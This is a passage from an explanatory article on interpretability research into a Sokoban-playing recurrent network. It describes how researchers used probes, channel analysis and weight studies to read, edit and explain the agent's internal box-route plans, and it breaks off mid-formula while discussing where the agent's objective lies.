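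Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested the agent on levels where it has to push boxes through a row of zigzag lanes. It solved these on boards up to fifteen by fifteen, with five lanes, but on all larger boards it got the boxes through only some of the lanes and not to the targets. The lanes offer few real choices, so a conventional search program should solve these levels fairly easily. The network seems to fail because the route is too long. However, it trained only on ten-by-ten boards, and its method may break down on routes much longer than those it met in training.

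In another medium-difficulty level, this one from the training set, the agent repeatedly pushes one box onto a target, then takes it off to make room for a second box. An agent that compared complete solutions would presumably notice that the second box needs a different target. Such failures are rare. They suggest that the network can plan for individual boxes without always checking that the plans fit together, but they don't show that it has no plan.

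Better behavioural tests would vary the number of decisions in a level separately from the length of its solution. This can be done by adding tempting dead ends, which don't change the solution's length, or by lengthening corridors, which adds no decisions. If the network needed more thinking time as dead ends were added, with solution length fixed, that would be better evidence that it considers alternatives. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a process that blocked off all the dead ends in parallel might need no extra time.

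The agent's behaviour shows that it isn't purely reactive, because its next move can change while the board stays the same. It also makes useful progress on a level before it moves a box, and the results affect its play for dozens of steps. But as Bush and colleagues put it, such behaviour "only partially answers" the question of whether the agent plans, since some other mechanism could produce it.

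The network could also be planning by extracting features, so the reader's objection may be wrong to treat the two as alternatives. For example, one feature the network computes for each square might be the direction in which a box will later leave that square. Across the board, these features would make up a route, and refining them would mean refining a plan. A network that computed only a danger map would also be refining features, but it would have no plan to read. Both networks might pass all the same behavioural tests, so researchers had to examine the Sokoban agent's activations to find out which one it resembles.

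## Reading the plan inside the network and changing it

A network that plans, unlike one that only computes a danger map, should represent where each box will go. Bush and colleagues looked for that information in their DRC(3,3), tracked how it developed, and then altered it to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. FAR.AI's researchers ran similar tests on their own agent at about the same time, on harder levels.

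### What to look for on each square

To find a plan, researchers first have to guess what form it takes. Bush and colleagues guessed that the plan would look more like a map than an ordered list of actions, because Sokoban's rules are local and the network keeps a separate memory for every square. They chose two concepts that apply to single squares. "Agent approach direction" is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. "Box push direction" is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

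Take a level with one box near the top left and a target in the bottom right-hand corner. If the agent pushes the box down twice and then right twice, the box push directions form this map, where v means down and > means right:

```
######
#    #
# v  #
# v  #
# >>.#
######
```

The other twelve floor squares, including the target, have the value "never". After the first push, the upper v also becomes "never", because no box will leave that square again. Researchers can fill in such a map only after the episode, when they know what the agent did. Finding the map in the network's activations before the agent moves would mean the network has predicted its own future play.

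When there are several boxes, a map of pushes is an incomplete plan because it omits the order in which the agent will move them and how it will walk from one to the next. The definition in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study allows for these gaps. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict its future actions from its present activations together with the position in which each action will occur, and if changing the activations changes those actions accordingly. A map can meet this definition because anyone who knows where the agent and the boxes are at a given moment can look up what happens next.

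Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network keeps a list of coming actions. They trained linear probes on the whole board's activations to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights, yet they did only slightly better than probes that saw nothing but the board. If the network does keep such a list, it isn't in a form that a linear probe can read.

### Training the probes

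The probes for the two map concepts are much smaller. A 1×1 probe takes the 32 numbers in one layer's cell state at one square, after the last of the three ticks. For each of the five values, it computes a weighted sum of these numbers, called a logit, and picks the value with the highest logit. It uses the same 5 × 32 = 160 weights on every square. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

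Accuracy would be a misleading score here. No box ever leaves most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of the true cases it finds. A macro F1 score averages this over the five values, so that "never" counts no more than "left". Averaging their published figures for each value gives these scores, where 1 is perfect:

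| What the probe sees | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The comparison with the raw board matters because the board largely determines what the agent will do. A powerful enough probe could compute the solution itself and score well even if the network represented no plan. A probe with 160 weights can't solve Sokoban, and the low scores on the raw board confirm this. But the one-square baseline is easy to beat, since its input doesn't show whether there is a wall next to the box. A stricter control would apply the same probe to an untrained network, whose random weights also mix in information from neighbouring squares.

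Giving the probes a 3×3 patch of the network's activations improved their scores only slightly, but roughly doubled the baseline's. The network therefore seems to store information about a square mostly at that square. All three layers contain this information, which suggests that the network works on one map repeatedly instead of planning in only one layer.

### Watching the plan form

Once a probe works, researchers can apply it after every tick and draw the resulting arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks, and compared the arrows at each tick with what the agent later did. The match improved over those ticks. The extra thinking time from the behavioural experiments therefore makes the network's map of the agent's future moves more accurate, which is better evidence of planning than a higher success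 rate.

In one hand-made level, the arrows first show a box going down a short corridor to the nearest target. This would fail because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't get to the other side of the box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that works. In other levels, the arrows at first lead two boxes to the same target, and then one of the routes switches to another target.

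Bush and colleagues take these corrections as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. That is plausible, but they chose the examples to illustrate the point, and a process that simply repairs routes as information arrives from distant squares might look the same. Their experiments with changing the walls during play fit either account. When they blocked a planned route with a new wall, the arrows moved to another route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows sometimes switched to it and sometimes stayed on the longer route. An agent that kept comparing its plan with all the alternatives should have found the shortcut every time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop working on them.

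They also removed the agent from the board. The network still produced routes from boxes to targets, though in some of these levels the routes later faded. Since there was no agent to move, the box arrows are evidently more than a by-product of choosing the next move.

Another set of levels connects the map to thinking time more directly. In each level, one box and target are next to each other at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target seals the corridor and loses the level. Bush and colleagues made 80 such levels for each of four corridor lengths, from 2 to 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels of a given length, the agent needed no thinking steps for the shortest corridors and one more for each increase in length, up to three for the longest. In examples with the longest corridors, the arrows for the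 agent's own path grew back from the far box towards the entrance, and the planned move for the first box changed only when they reached it.

The probes also help show what the network computes while the agent paces in circles, which the behavioural tests left open. Taufeeque and colleagues compared steps inside these cycles with steps at the same point in other episodes. On hard levels, the F1 score of their box-direction probe was about 51% when a cycle began and 68% at the same point in other episodes, so the agent tended to pace when its plan was poor. On average, the plan improved faster during cycles. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, against 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by about two squares per step instead of 1.4. The two distributions overlap, so some cycles probably do nothing for the plan.

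### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses, but if the arrows are a plan, changing them should change what the agent does. Bush and colleagues changed the arrows using the probe's own weights. For example, the 32 weights for "left" form a direction in activation space, and adding them to the cell state at a square makes the network represent "left" more strongly there.

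They built two kinds of level in which the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes, and tried to make it take the longer one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long route. In Box-Shortcut levels, it can push one box to a target by a short or a long route. The intervention added the "never" weights to squares on the short route at every step. It also added the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route until the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

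Each kind had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. As a control, Bush and colleagues repeated everything with the weights of untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar size. The table shows the percentage of interventions that succeeded:

| Layer changed | Agent route, trained probe | Agent route, random probe | Box route, trained probe | Box route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
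| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did far better than the random ones in most cases, and the decoded arrows in the examples also moved to the long route. The random probes still succeeded surprisingly often, presumably because almost any large disturbance on the short route sometimes drives the agent off it. Their results also varied widely between probes. The box result at layer 1 is the weakest of the six, because the trained probes' 56.2% success rate is not very far above the random probes' 31.5%.

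Leaving out the "never" weights made the interventions less successful, especially for agent routes. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network relies more on which squares to avoid when it plans agent routes than when it plans box routes. Small interventions had little effect, and very large ones pushed the activations so far from their normal range that success fell again.

Many kinds of damage make an agent play worse, so making it play better is more impressive. Bush and colleagues therefore also tried 200 blocked-corridor levels, all of which the agent fails without thinking time. In one version, they changed the representation only at the corridor's entrance square, adding the weights for the agent stepping onto it but nothing about the box it was about to push there. At layer 2 this was highly successful, and the agent moved the box out of the way and solved the level. Changing the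 representation of a later move had altered an earlier move, as expected if the network uses the map to plan.

Changing the box's direction instead did no better than random weights at layer 2, but it worked well at layer 3, where the agent-only change worked less well. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3. This is a reasonable guess from one pattern of success rates, but confirming it would take an analysis of the weights.

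### Harder levels and a more exact intervention

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to know whether such interventions also work on ordinary difficult levels. Their probes read the hidden state and cell state in all three layers, a total of 192 numbers per square. They trained and tested the probes on the hard Boxoban levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then.

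The box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 86.4%, and it predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is longer than a typical solution. The 90% figure covers only pushes that the agent went on to make, so unlike the F1 score, it doesn't count predicted pushes that never happened.

To intervene, they raised the logit of the desired direction to a chosen level a, using the smallest change in the activations that would achieve it. If h is the vector of activations and p is the vector of the probe's weights for that direction, the logit is h·p, and the new activations are

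h′ = h + p · max(0, a − h·p) / |p|²

Suppose a square had only two activations, h = (−1, 2), with probe weights p = (3, 4) and a = 30. The logit starts at −3 + 8 = 5, so it has to rise by 25. The squared length of p is 9 + 16 = 25, so the fraction is 1 and the formula adds p exactly once:

h′ = (−1, 2) + (3, 4) = (2, 6)

The new logit is 6 + 24 = 30, as intended. Bush and colleagues' basic method always adds p once, so here it would give nearly the same result, 31. The difference between the methods depends on the starting logit. With h = (3, 4), the logit is already 25, so the formula adds only a fifth of p, giving (3.6, 4.8), whereas adding all of p would raise the logit to 50. If the logit is already above 30, the formula changes nothing. FAR.AI's method also sets the logits for the other four values to zero, so that the old direction doesn't interfere with the new one.

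They then counted how often the agent's action changed as intended. The average effect treats each alternative direction as a separate attempt. The best case asks only whether at least one of the three alternatives worked without getting the box stuck in an obvious way. All figures are percentages:

| Probe | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
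| Agent directions | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The gap between 49.3% and 82.5% exists largely because many alternative pushes are bad. The agent tended not to follow a changed arrow if doing so would push a box against a wall and the agent's later route needed the box away from the wall. The network may have checked the new arrow against the rest of its plan, or the edit may have failed because it changed only one square and the activations on other squares still pointed to the old route. Taufeeque and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their figures can't rule out the first.

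The edits also tended not to last. On a nearly empty board, the researchers steered a box along a roundabout route for four steps and then stopped intervening. The agent then found a shorter route from there and took it. In most cases where they imposed a poor plan and then left the agent alone, it replaced the plan with a better one. Controlling such an agent by editing its plan would therefore require repeated edits.

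The two groups' results seem to conflict. Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent's walking path almost every time but had more trouble with boxes, while FAR.AI could redirect boxes fairly reliably and the agent hardly at all. Differences between the levels they used probably explain most of this. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent chooses a path while it isn't pushing anything, so its own planned path determines where it goes. On hard levels it is often pushing a box, and then the box's planned route seems to take priority. The groups also defined the concept differently. FAR.AI's agent probe predicts how the agent will leave a square, which Bush and colleagues had found their one-square probes predicted less accurately than how it arrives. Bush and colleagues also intervened on several squares at once, for many steps.

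### Path channels

The 2024 study already contained a hint that probes might be unnecessary. Taufeeque and colleagues had trained sparse autoencoders to find readable features in the hidden state, but each feature they found was also present in a single channel. The channels matched the agent's actual next action better than the autoencoder features did.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues followed this up by looking at all 96 channels of the hidden state, 32 in each layer, one at a time. They found that many work like one of the maps above, restricted to a single direction. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation at a square means that a box will move right from there. (In some channels the strong values are negative.) They sorted the channels by hand into seven groups:

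| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Where boxes will move in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Where the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| Grid next action | The next action, marked at the agent's square | 4 |
| Pooled next action | The next action, marked on every square | 4 |
| Entity | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
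| No label | Nothing the researchers could identify | 21 |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are called path channels. Box routes feed into the agent-movement channels. From these the network extracts the next action, first at the agent's square and then across the board, where the output layers read it. Some of the network's weights create and extend these routes.

The path channels can represent later pushes across a square, which the probes' labels leave out. A probe assigns each square one value, so it can describe only the next push. For example, two boxes may have to cross the same square at different times, the first going right and the second going down. The network represents both pushes using separate short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. A long-term "down" channel can be active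 at the square well in advance, while a short-term channel represents the push to the right. After that push, the short-term "down" channel becomes active as well.

To check the labels that people had assigned to channels by eye, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66% with the activations, compared with 21% from the current board alone, so these channels clearly carry information about the agent's later moves. However, the groups are less distinct than their names suggest. The unlabelled channels reached 40%, compared with 16% from the board alone, and that 40% is not far below the 48% for the combined path channels. Some of the unlabelled channels probably also carry information about the plan.

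To test whether the agent needs the path channels, the researchers erased what a set of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board and the remaining channels. The solve rate on medium levels fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. Because the first set is larger, they also tried 37 path channels picked at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends heavily on the information the path channels carry over, and less on what the others carry over.

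They also changed the channels directly and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action. These scores correspond to the best case in the probe experiments:

| What the researchers changed | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7 |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9 |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1 |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3 |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2 |
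| Box-direction probe | 82.5 |
| Agent-direction probe | 20.7 |

For the agent's own movements, the channels work much better than the probe. Excluding the moments when the agent is pushing a box would probably raise their score further, since the agent-movement channels affect its behaviour only when it isn't pushing one. For boxes, the difference is small, 86.3% against 82.5%, and the margins of error overlap. Overall, reading single channels works at least as well as using a trained probe and is simpler.

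FAR.AI's four other DRC(3,3) networks have the same kind of channel. An automatic search for channels that predict later moves well found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each. This search is only approximate. On the main network, where the researchers could check it against their own labels, it identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%.

### Why a good probe can be a poor handle

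Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to probe training, which gives weight to any channel that improves prediction, including channels that merely correlate with the plan. An intervention based on the probe then changes those channels as well.

In the worked example, the intervention changed the two activations by 3 and 4. Suppose only the first influences the agent, and the second is a by-product that is easier to read. The logit still reaches 30 and the probe's output indicates that the plan has changed, but more than half of the change in activations is in the second, which has no effect on the agent. Increasing a would move the first activation more, but could disrupt the network in other ways.

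The box-direction probe redirected the agent in most situations, so the paper's summary that probes find a predictive representation and not a causal one goes a little too far. The "next box" probe fits that summary better. It had a slightly higher F1 score than the agent-direction probe, but changing the representation it found affected the agent's action in only 5.5% of attempts. Someone who had looked only at the probe's predictions might have concluded that the network uses this representation to pick its next box.

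A high intervention score can mislead in the opposite way. The pooled next action channels control the agent almost perfectly, but they hold only the next move, just before the output layers use it. A network without any plan would need something similar. Researchers can show that a representation is a plan only if it predicts moves far ahead and editing it changes the agent's behaviour. The box-movement channels meet both conditions better than any other representation in these experiments.

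### Playing on larger boards

Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to replace the last layers of FAR.AI's agent, because only those layers restrict it to ten-by-ten boards. At every square, a probe uses the third layer's hidden state to score each of the four possible next actions. A small formula then combines the scores across the board, using their average, their maximum and the share of squares with a positive score.

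The replacement has 135 parameters, while the original layers have about 800,000. The researchers fitted the combining formula on 3,000 levels to imitate the original layers, and the replacement chose the same action as those layers 77.9% of the time on new medium levels. So few parameters are enough because the network's four pooled next-action channels already encode the next action on every square.

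On the puzzle collections from outside Boxoban, the modified network solved 221 of the 486 levels that fit within ten by ten squares, 38 of the 203 that exceed ten squares in one dimension, and 64 of the 484 that exceed it in both. The largest boards it solved have nearly four times the area of its training boards. Nobody retrained the convolutional layers, so whatever they learned about planning can't be specific to one board size.

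The failures are harder to interpret. Many of these puzzles are difficult for people too, and the network already failed more than half of the small ones. The readout also disagrees with the original layers on more than one move in five, and one wrong push can lose a level even if the plan inside the network is correct.

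## Tracing how the network builds its plan

The convolutional layers can plan on boards much larger than any they trained on, so the process that builds routes must work in much the same way on every square. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for that process in the network's weights. Because the same weights apply on every board, an explanation based on them should be more general than one based on the activations from a few levels. The team studied the best of the DRC(3,3) networks that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues released, so others can check every step. In the abstract, they call the result a partial reverse-engineering. The paper explains in detail how a route for one box forms, but explains much less about how the network decides which box to move when.

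### How a route starts and grows

The network's four gates and its memory are a lot to follow at once. Since the cell state carries little that matters from one move to the next, Taufeeque and colleagues could treat what survives of it as a constant, μ. The hidden state is then roughly

h ≈ o ⊙ tanh(μ + i ⊙ j)

Here i is the new content, j controls how much of it the layer writes, and o controls how much the layer passes on. All three depend on earlier hidden states, so the weights to examine are those that connect one path channel to another. Each connection is a kernel, a three-by-three grid of weights that determines how a square's new activation depends on the old activations of that square and its eight neighbours.

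A kernel that connects a "box right" channel to itself can extend a planned route. If its only large weight is for the left-hand neighbour, a square becomes active when the square to its left was active, so the route grows one square to the right each time the network applies the kernel. If the large weight is for the right-hand neighbour, the route grows backwards, towards where the box would have come from. Taufeeque and colleagues found both kinds of kernel, which they call linear plan extension kernels.

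Turn plan extension kernels connect channels for different directions, such as "box right" and "box up", and can add a bend at either end of a route. Their weights are smaller than those of the kernels for going straight, so a route tends to continue in a straight line and turn only when it can't go any further.

A planning program needs a transition model, which predicts the position that results from each move. The extension kernels contain part of one, because they encode the rule that a push moves a box to the next square. But this pattern is clear only in averages over many kernels. When Taufeeque and colleagues plotted the individual kernels between "box down" channels, most didn't show the ideal pattern. Presumably many irregular kernels jointly encode this rule, and their errors largely cancel out.

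The network builds routes from both boxes and targets. The researchers combined the encoder's weights with those of a gate into a single nine-by-nine filter, which covers four squares in each direction. For a "box right" channel, such a filter typically activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. One segment then grows forwards from the box and another backwards from the target until they meet. This explains how the arrows that Bush and colleagues decoded grew from both ends.

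The extension kernels alone would push a route too far. In one example, applying them to a finished route produced activation that spilled over at both ends. The encoder and the channels that mark targets added negative values there, which cancelled the excess. Negative values also stop routes at walls. If the gates are left out, the new activation R of a "box right" channel at a square s is roughly this sum:

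```
new R(s) ≈ start(s) + a·R(left of s) + c·R(right of s)
           + t·turns(s) − stop(s) − k·others(s)
```

The start term comes from nearby boxes and targets. The weight a extends a route forwards, c extends it backwards, and t, which is smaller than both, lets routes in other directions turn in this direction. The stop term comes from walls and the ends of routes. The last term is the combined activation of the other directions on the same square, and it matters when routes compete.

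### Choosing between two equally good routes

To study this competition, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two equally good routes for a box. The board on the left below is another such level. The box can go down and then right (middle map), or right and then down (map on the right). Each route takes the agent nine moves.

```
#######     #######     #######
#@    #     #     #     #     #
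# $   #     # v   #     # >>>v#
#  ## #     # v## #     #  ##v#
#  ## #     # v## #     #  ##v#
#    .#     # >>>.#     #    .#
#######     #######     #######
```

On the first tick, the encoder starts four segments. On the box's square, both "box down" and "box right" become active. Near the target, "box right" becomes active on the squares to its left and "box down" on the squares above it. Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen these segments until they meet in the bottom left and top right corners. The network now contains two complete routes, which conflict only on the box's square, where "box down" and "box right" are both active.

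The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another on the same square, while each direction reinforces itself. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. A small calculation shows how it turns a slight lead into a clear decision. Suppose there are two directions, and at every tick each one's new activation is 1.5 times its own old activation minus 0.6 times the other's, with a minimum of zero. These numbers are made up, but their ratio is about the same as that between the average strengths of these connections in the trained network.

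| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 |

Something similar happened in the real network. Both routes had similar activations at first, but during steps 1 and 2 the gap between them widened until only the slightly stronger one, which began with "down", remained. Setting the kernels connecting the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero kept both routes active, so these kernels had suppressed the weaker route. In the calculation an exact tie would never break, but the trained weights aren't perfectly symmetrical, so one direction will usually start slightly stronger.

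This mechanism might explain why Bush and colleagues' agent sometimes kept to a long route after they opened a shortcut. An established route would suppress a new one at the square where they split, even if the new one was shorter. This is only a guess, because Taufeeque and colleagues studied a different DRC(3,3) network.

### Giving up a route that fails

A network biased toward going straight will often run into dead ends. A conventional search program can keep a record of the last junction and return to it, but the Sokoban network can backtrack without such a record. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the extension kernels carry these along a route in the same way as positive values. A negative value at one end of a route can therefore weaken the route square by square, back to a point where another branch is strong enough to take over.

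Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process on a 20×20 level. The route grew backwards from the target to a junction, where it could continue upwards or turn left. It went up because the weights for going straight are larger. It then reached a wall, turned and ran into another wall. By step 5, a "box right" channel had strong negative values at the second wall. These travelled back along the route and weakened the upward branch at the junction, so the left branch became active instead. Taufeeque and colleagues' conference slides show the correct route in place at step 9.

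To test this explanation, the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive. The network then extended the plan straight through the wall instead of backtracking. They repeated the intervention on moments from 512 levels, and it worked in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. The winner-takes-all mechanism may account for some of this difference because it acts only on short-term channels, where a rival direction can suppress a route even without a negative signal from a wall.

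The basic idea is easier to see in an earlier FAR.AI post, *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, which describes a small network studied in February 2023. The network finds the path between two points in a maze without loops by filling dead ends with negative values. A junction becomes negative if all the branches leading into it are negative, and positive if one of them is positive. The filling continues from each negative junction until only the path remains. The post calls this network technically a learned optimizer, but says it can optimize for only a very limited range of goals. The Sokoban network has a harder job because it has to find routes for several boxes and can reuse a square at different times.

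The weights suggest that this process may count as search by the definition Taufeeque and colleagues used in 2024, although they tentatively concluded that it did not. The network builds several partial routes, weakens those that hit walls, and selects among those that are left. Whether it also evaluates them, as the definition requires, depends on what the strength of a route's activations measures.

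The process still differs from A*, which generates whole board positions and examines them one after another, whereas the Sokoban network extends many routes at once on a single map of the board. The time it takes should therefore depend mainly on how far a route has to grow and how often it has to backtrack, and much less on how many alternatives there are. This fits the finding that the number of thinking steps the agent needed on a level tended to increase with the length of the solution but was only weakly related to the number of positions A* expanded. The paper's abstract calls this a "planning-like algorithm", which seems about right.

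### From the box's route to the agent's next move

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. A kernel in the network copies the "box down" route into an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. In the worked level, the box has to go down from its starting square, so "agent down" becomes active on the square above the box, which is directly right of the agent.

The agent-movement channels plan the agent's walk to each box with their own extension kernels, which grow a path between the agent and the box and stop at both. The box channels find a route from each box to a target, and the agent channels combine copies of those routes with the walks in between.

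At this point the network contains a whole path, but the agent can make only one move. Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the network extracts that move over the three ticks of a step. At the first tick, one channel marks the agent's square. By the second, the grid next-action channel for the coming move is strongly active on that square, and the agent channels for that move's direction inhibit the grid next-action channels for the other three directions. The network then takes the maximum of each grid next-action channel over the whole board. By the third tick, the pooled next-action channel for the coming move is active on every square, and the final layers turn it into a move. The researchers found the forget gate to be important only here, because these channels have to accumulate a signal over several ticks.

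After the agent makes a move, the network has to erase that move from the plan. At the first tick of the next step, the encoder detects the new positions of the agent and the boxes and erases the move by sending the path channels a signal with the opposite sign to the plan. The planned route therefore shortens from the agent's end as the agent follows it. The stop signals keep the extension kernels from filling in the erased squares again.

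Erasing a move also lets a later push from the same square enter the short-term channels. Suppose one box will go right from a square now and another will go down from it later. A long-term "box down" channel holds the later push and is unaffected by the winner-takes-all mechanism. It keeps sending its signal to a short-term "box down" channel, but the short-term "box right" channel closes gate j of that channel, which prevents the signal from being written to memory. Once the push to the right has happened and the encoder has erased it, the gate opens and the downward push moves into the short-term channel.

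### Extending the network's reach by changing its weights

If extension kernels build the plan, their strength should limit how far it can reach. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on the zigzag levels, which the agent solves only up to 15×15, and on larger versions of the backtracking level, which it solves at 20×20 but not at 30×30 or 40×40. On a 40×40 version, the activations in the box channels faded as a route grew, and the plan couldn't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. The network was trained only on 10×10 boards, which never required a much longer reach.

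The researchers then multiplied all the weights that carry hidden states between layers and ticks by 1.2, without retraining. The network could now solve zigzag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40. On much larger levels, the routes still faded before they were complete.

Larger factors can extend the reach further but make the network unstable. With a factor of 1.4, one plan got stuck in a loop and couldn't backtrack, while the activations on other squares changed chaotically at every step.

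A simplified calculation shows why there is so little room for adjustment. If an activation keeps 80% of its strength with each square it travels, only 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the 80% to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares and 20% after 40. Multiplying them by 1.4 gives 112%, so the signal grows as it travels, and a wrong route may become too strong for the negative values from a wall to erase. The real network has gates that limit such growth, so its numbers will be different.

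The experiment is good evidence that fading signals cause the failures on large boards, but weaker evidence for the details of the algorithm, since anyone who had seen the activations fade might have tried stronger weights. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels worked less well, as did scaling all the network's weights. Other channels evidently help to maintain a route, or else must grow in proportion to keep the extension and stop signals in balance.

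### When the mechanism appears and whether it recurs

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined saved copies of the network from different points in training to find out when the winner-takes-all mechanism appeared. They averaged the weights that connect each direction's short-term box channels to themselves ("self") and to those of other directions ("cross"), and combined them in one score:

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

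In the first 10 million steps, the weights were close to zero and the score was about −1. The score then rose quickly and reached +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training.

The formula makes this change look more abrupt than it may have been. Whenever self is positive and cross is negative, the score is exactly +1, even if both weights are tiny. The score therefore shows when the weights got the right signs, but the mechanism may still have been weak then. The weights kept growing for the rest of training, to average strengths of about 0.5 for self and 0.2 for cross. Still, the structure was in place before 70 million steps, when FAR.AI's behavioural tests already showed a strong benefit from thinking time.

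The structure might have been peculiar to one network, so the researchers looked for it in the four other DRC(3,3) networks. An automatic search selected channels that predicted a given kind of future move with an AUC above 0.95. The AUC is the chance that a channel ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A channel counted as long-term if it predicted moves 10 to 50 steps ahead and did better at 50 steps than at the next step. Each network had 21 to 28 channels for box movements and 6 to 8 for agent movements, and two to five of these were long-term.

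All four networks also had kernels that extend routes forwards and backwards, again on average. Most of the networks show the expected winner-takes-all pattern, but some connections between different directions are weak instead of negative. It seems fairly safe to conclude that a DRC(3,3) trained on these levels with this reward usually learns this algorithm. The four networks differ from the main one only in their random seed, so they don't provide evidence about other architectures or rewards.

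### What remains unexplained

The largest gap in the explanation concerns levels with several boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what makes the network switch between boxes. The extension kernels explain how each box gets a route but not how the network orders the routes, and a wrong order can make the level unsolvable. This gap also matters for the search for an objective, because a preference for one box or target over another might affect the order of the pushes without changing the routes.

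Some choices of route are puzzling too. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes makes the network switch to another route, even though the new route isn't better. A winner-takes-all mechanism could explain how small differences decide between two nearly equal routes, but not why the network sometimes settles on a clearly worse one.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 21 channels they couldn't interpret as not very useful, although some probably carry information about the plan. They also don't fully understand some of the channels they labelled. In one channel they grouped with the combined paths, the activation on a single square stays constant for the first half of an episode and then rises steadily. They suspect the channel tracks either time or the value estimate. Another channel, in the group that marks targets, boxes and the agent, is very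 important, since ablating it changed what happened on 18 of 20 levels.

Filling these gaps by hand would take a lot of work, and Taufeeque and colleagues ended their slides by asking whether the network could serve as a test case for automating interpretability. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tried something close to this. They gave groups of six AI research agents Bush and colleagues' trained Sokoban network and asked them whether such networks form internal plans. The agents had no internet access or human help. Du and Chung divided the original paper's findings into 11 parts, and the agents' reports contained 75.8% of them on average. Two other automated research systems recovered between 6% and 19%.

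The agents were good at finding representations with probes but worse at changing them or explaining how the network uses them. They never found that the network plans from both ends, although they had its weights. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals for research beyond the paper and scored three quarters of them one or two out of five for focusing too much on minor details. Du and Chung used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer models may do better. The original paper also came out before these models did, so they may have seen it in training. If they did, 75.8% would overstate what they can discover by themselves.

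## Finding what the agent is planning for

The goal of a planning program such as A* is easy to locate in its code. One piece of code checks whether every box is on a target, and another counts the moves. If a programmer replaced both pieces, the rest of the program would search for the best way to reach a different goal. If the Sokoban network has an objective in this sense, some part of it should play a similar role. There are four main candidates: the value head (the output layer that predicts reward), the channels that mark targets, the strength of the activations in the path channels, and the kernels that extend routes.

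### The value head

The agent can't be using the value head's output to choose moves, even though the value head was trained to predict reward and so seems the obvious place to look for the agent's goal. The policy has its own output layer, and the value estimate isn't fed back into the network, so deleting the value head after training wouldn't change how the agent plays.

The network might still compute values for different plans at an earlier stage. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for such values by training linear probes to predict the value head's output. Probes that used a layer's activations across the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer. Probes that used one square at a time explained 41.0% to 79.2%. The researchers then checked by eye whether the one-square probes gave different values to different plans and found no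 such pattern.

The whole-board result is less impressive than it looks. When the researchers averaged each channel over the board first, which throws away all information about where anything is, the probe still explained 95.2% to 99.5%. They think that it indirectly counts the squares the agent will step on. A count would nearly be enough. Leaving out discounting, an agent that will place its last k boxes in n more steps has a return of

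10 + k − 0.1n

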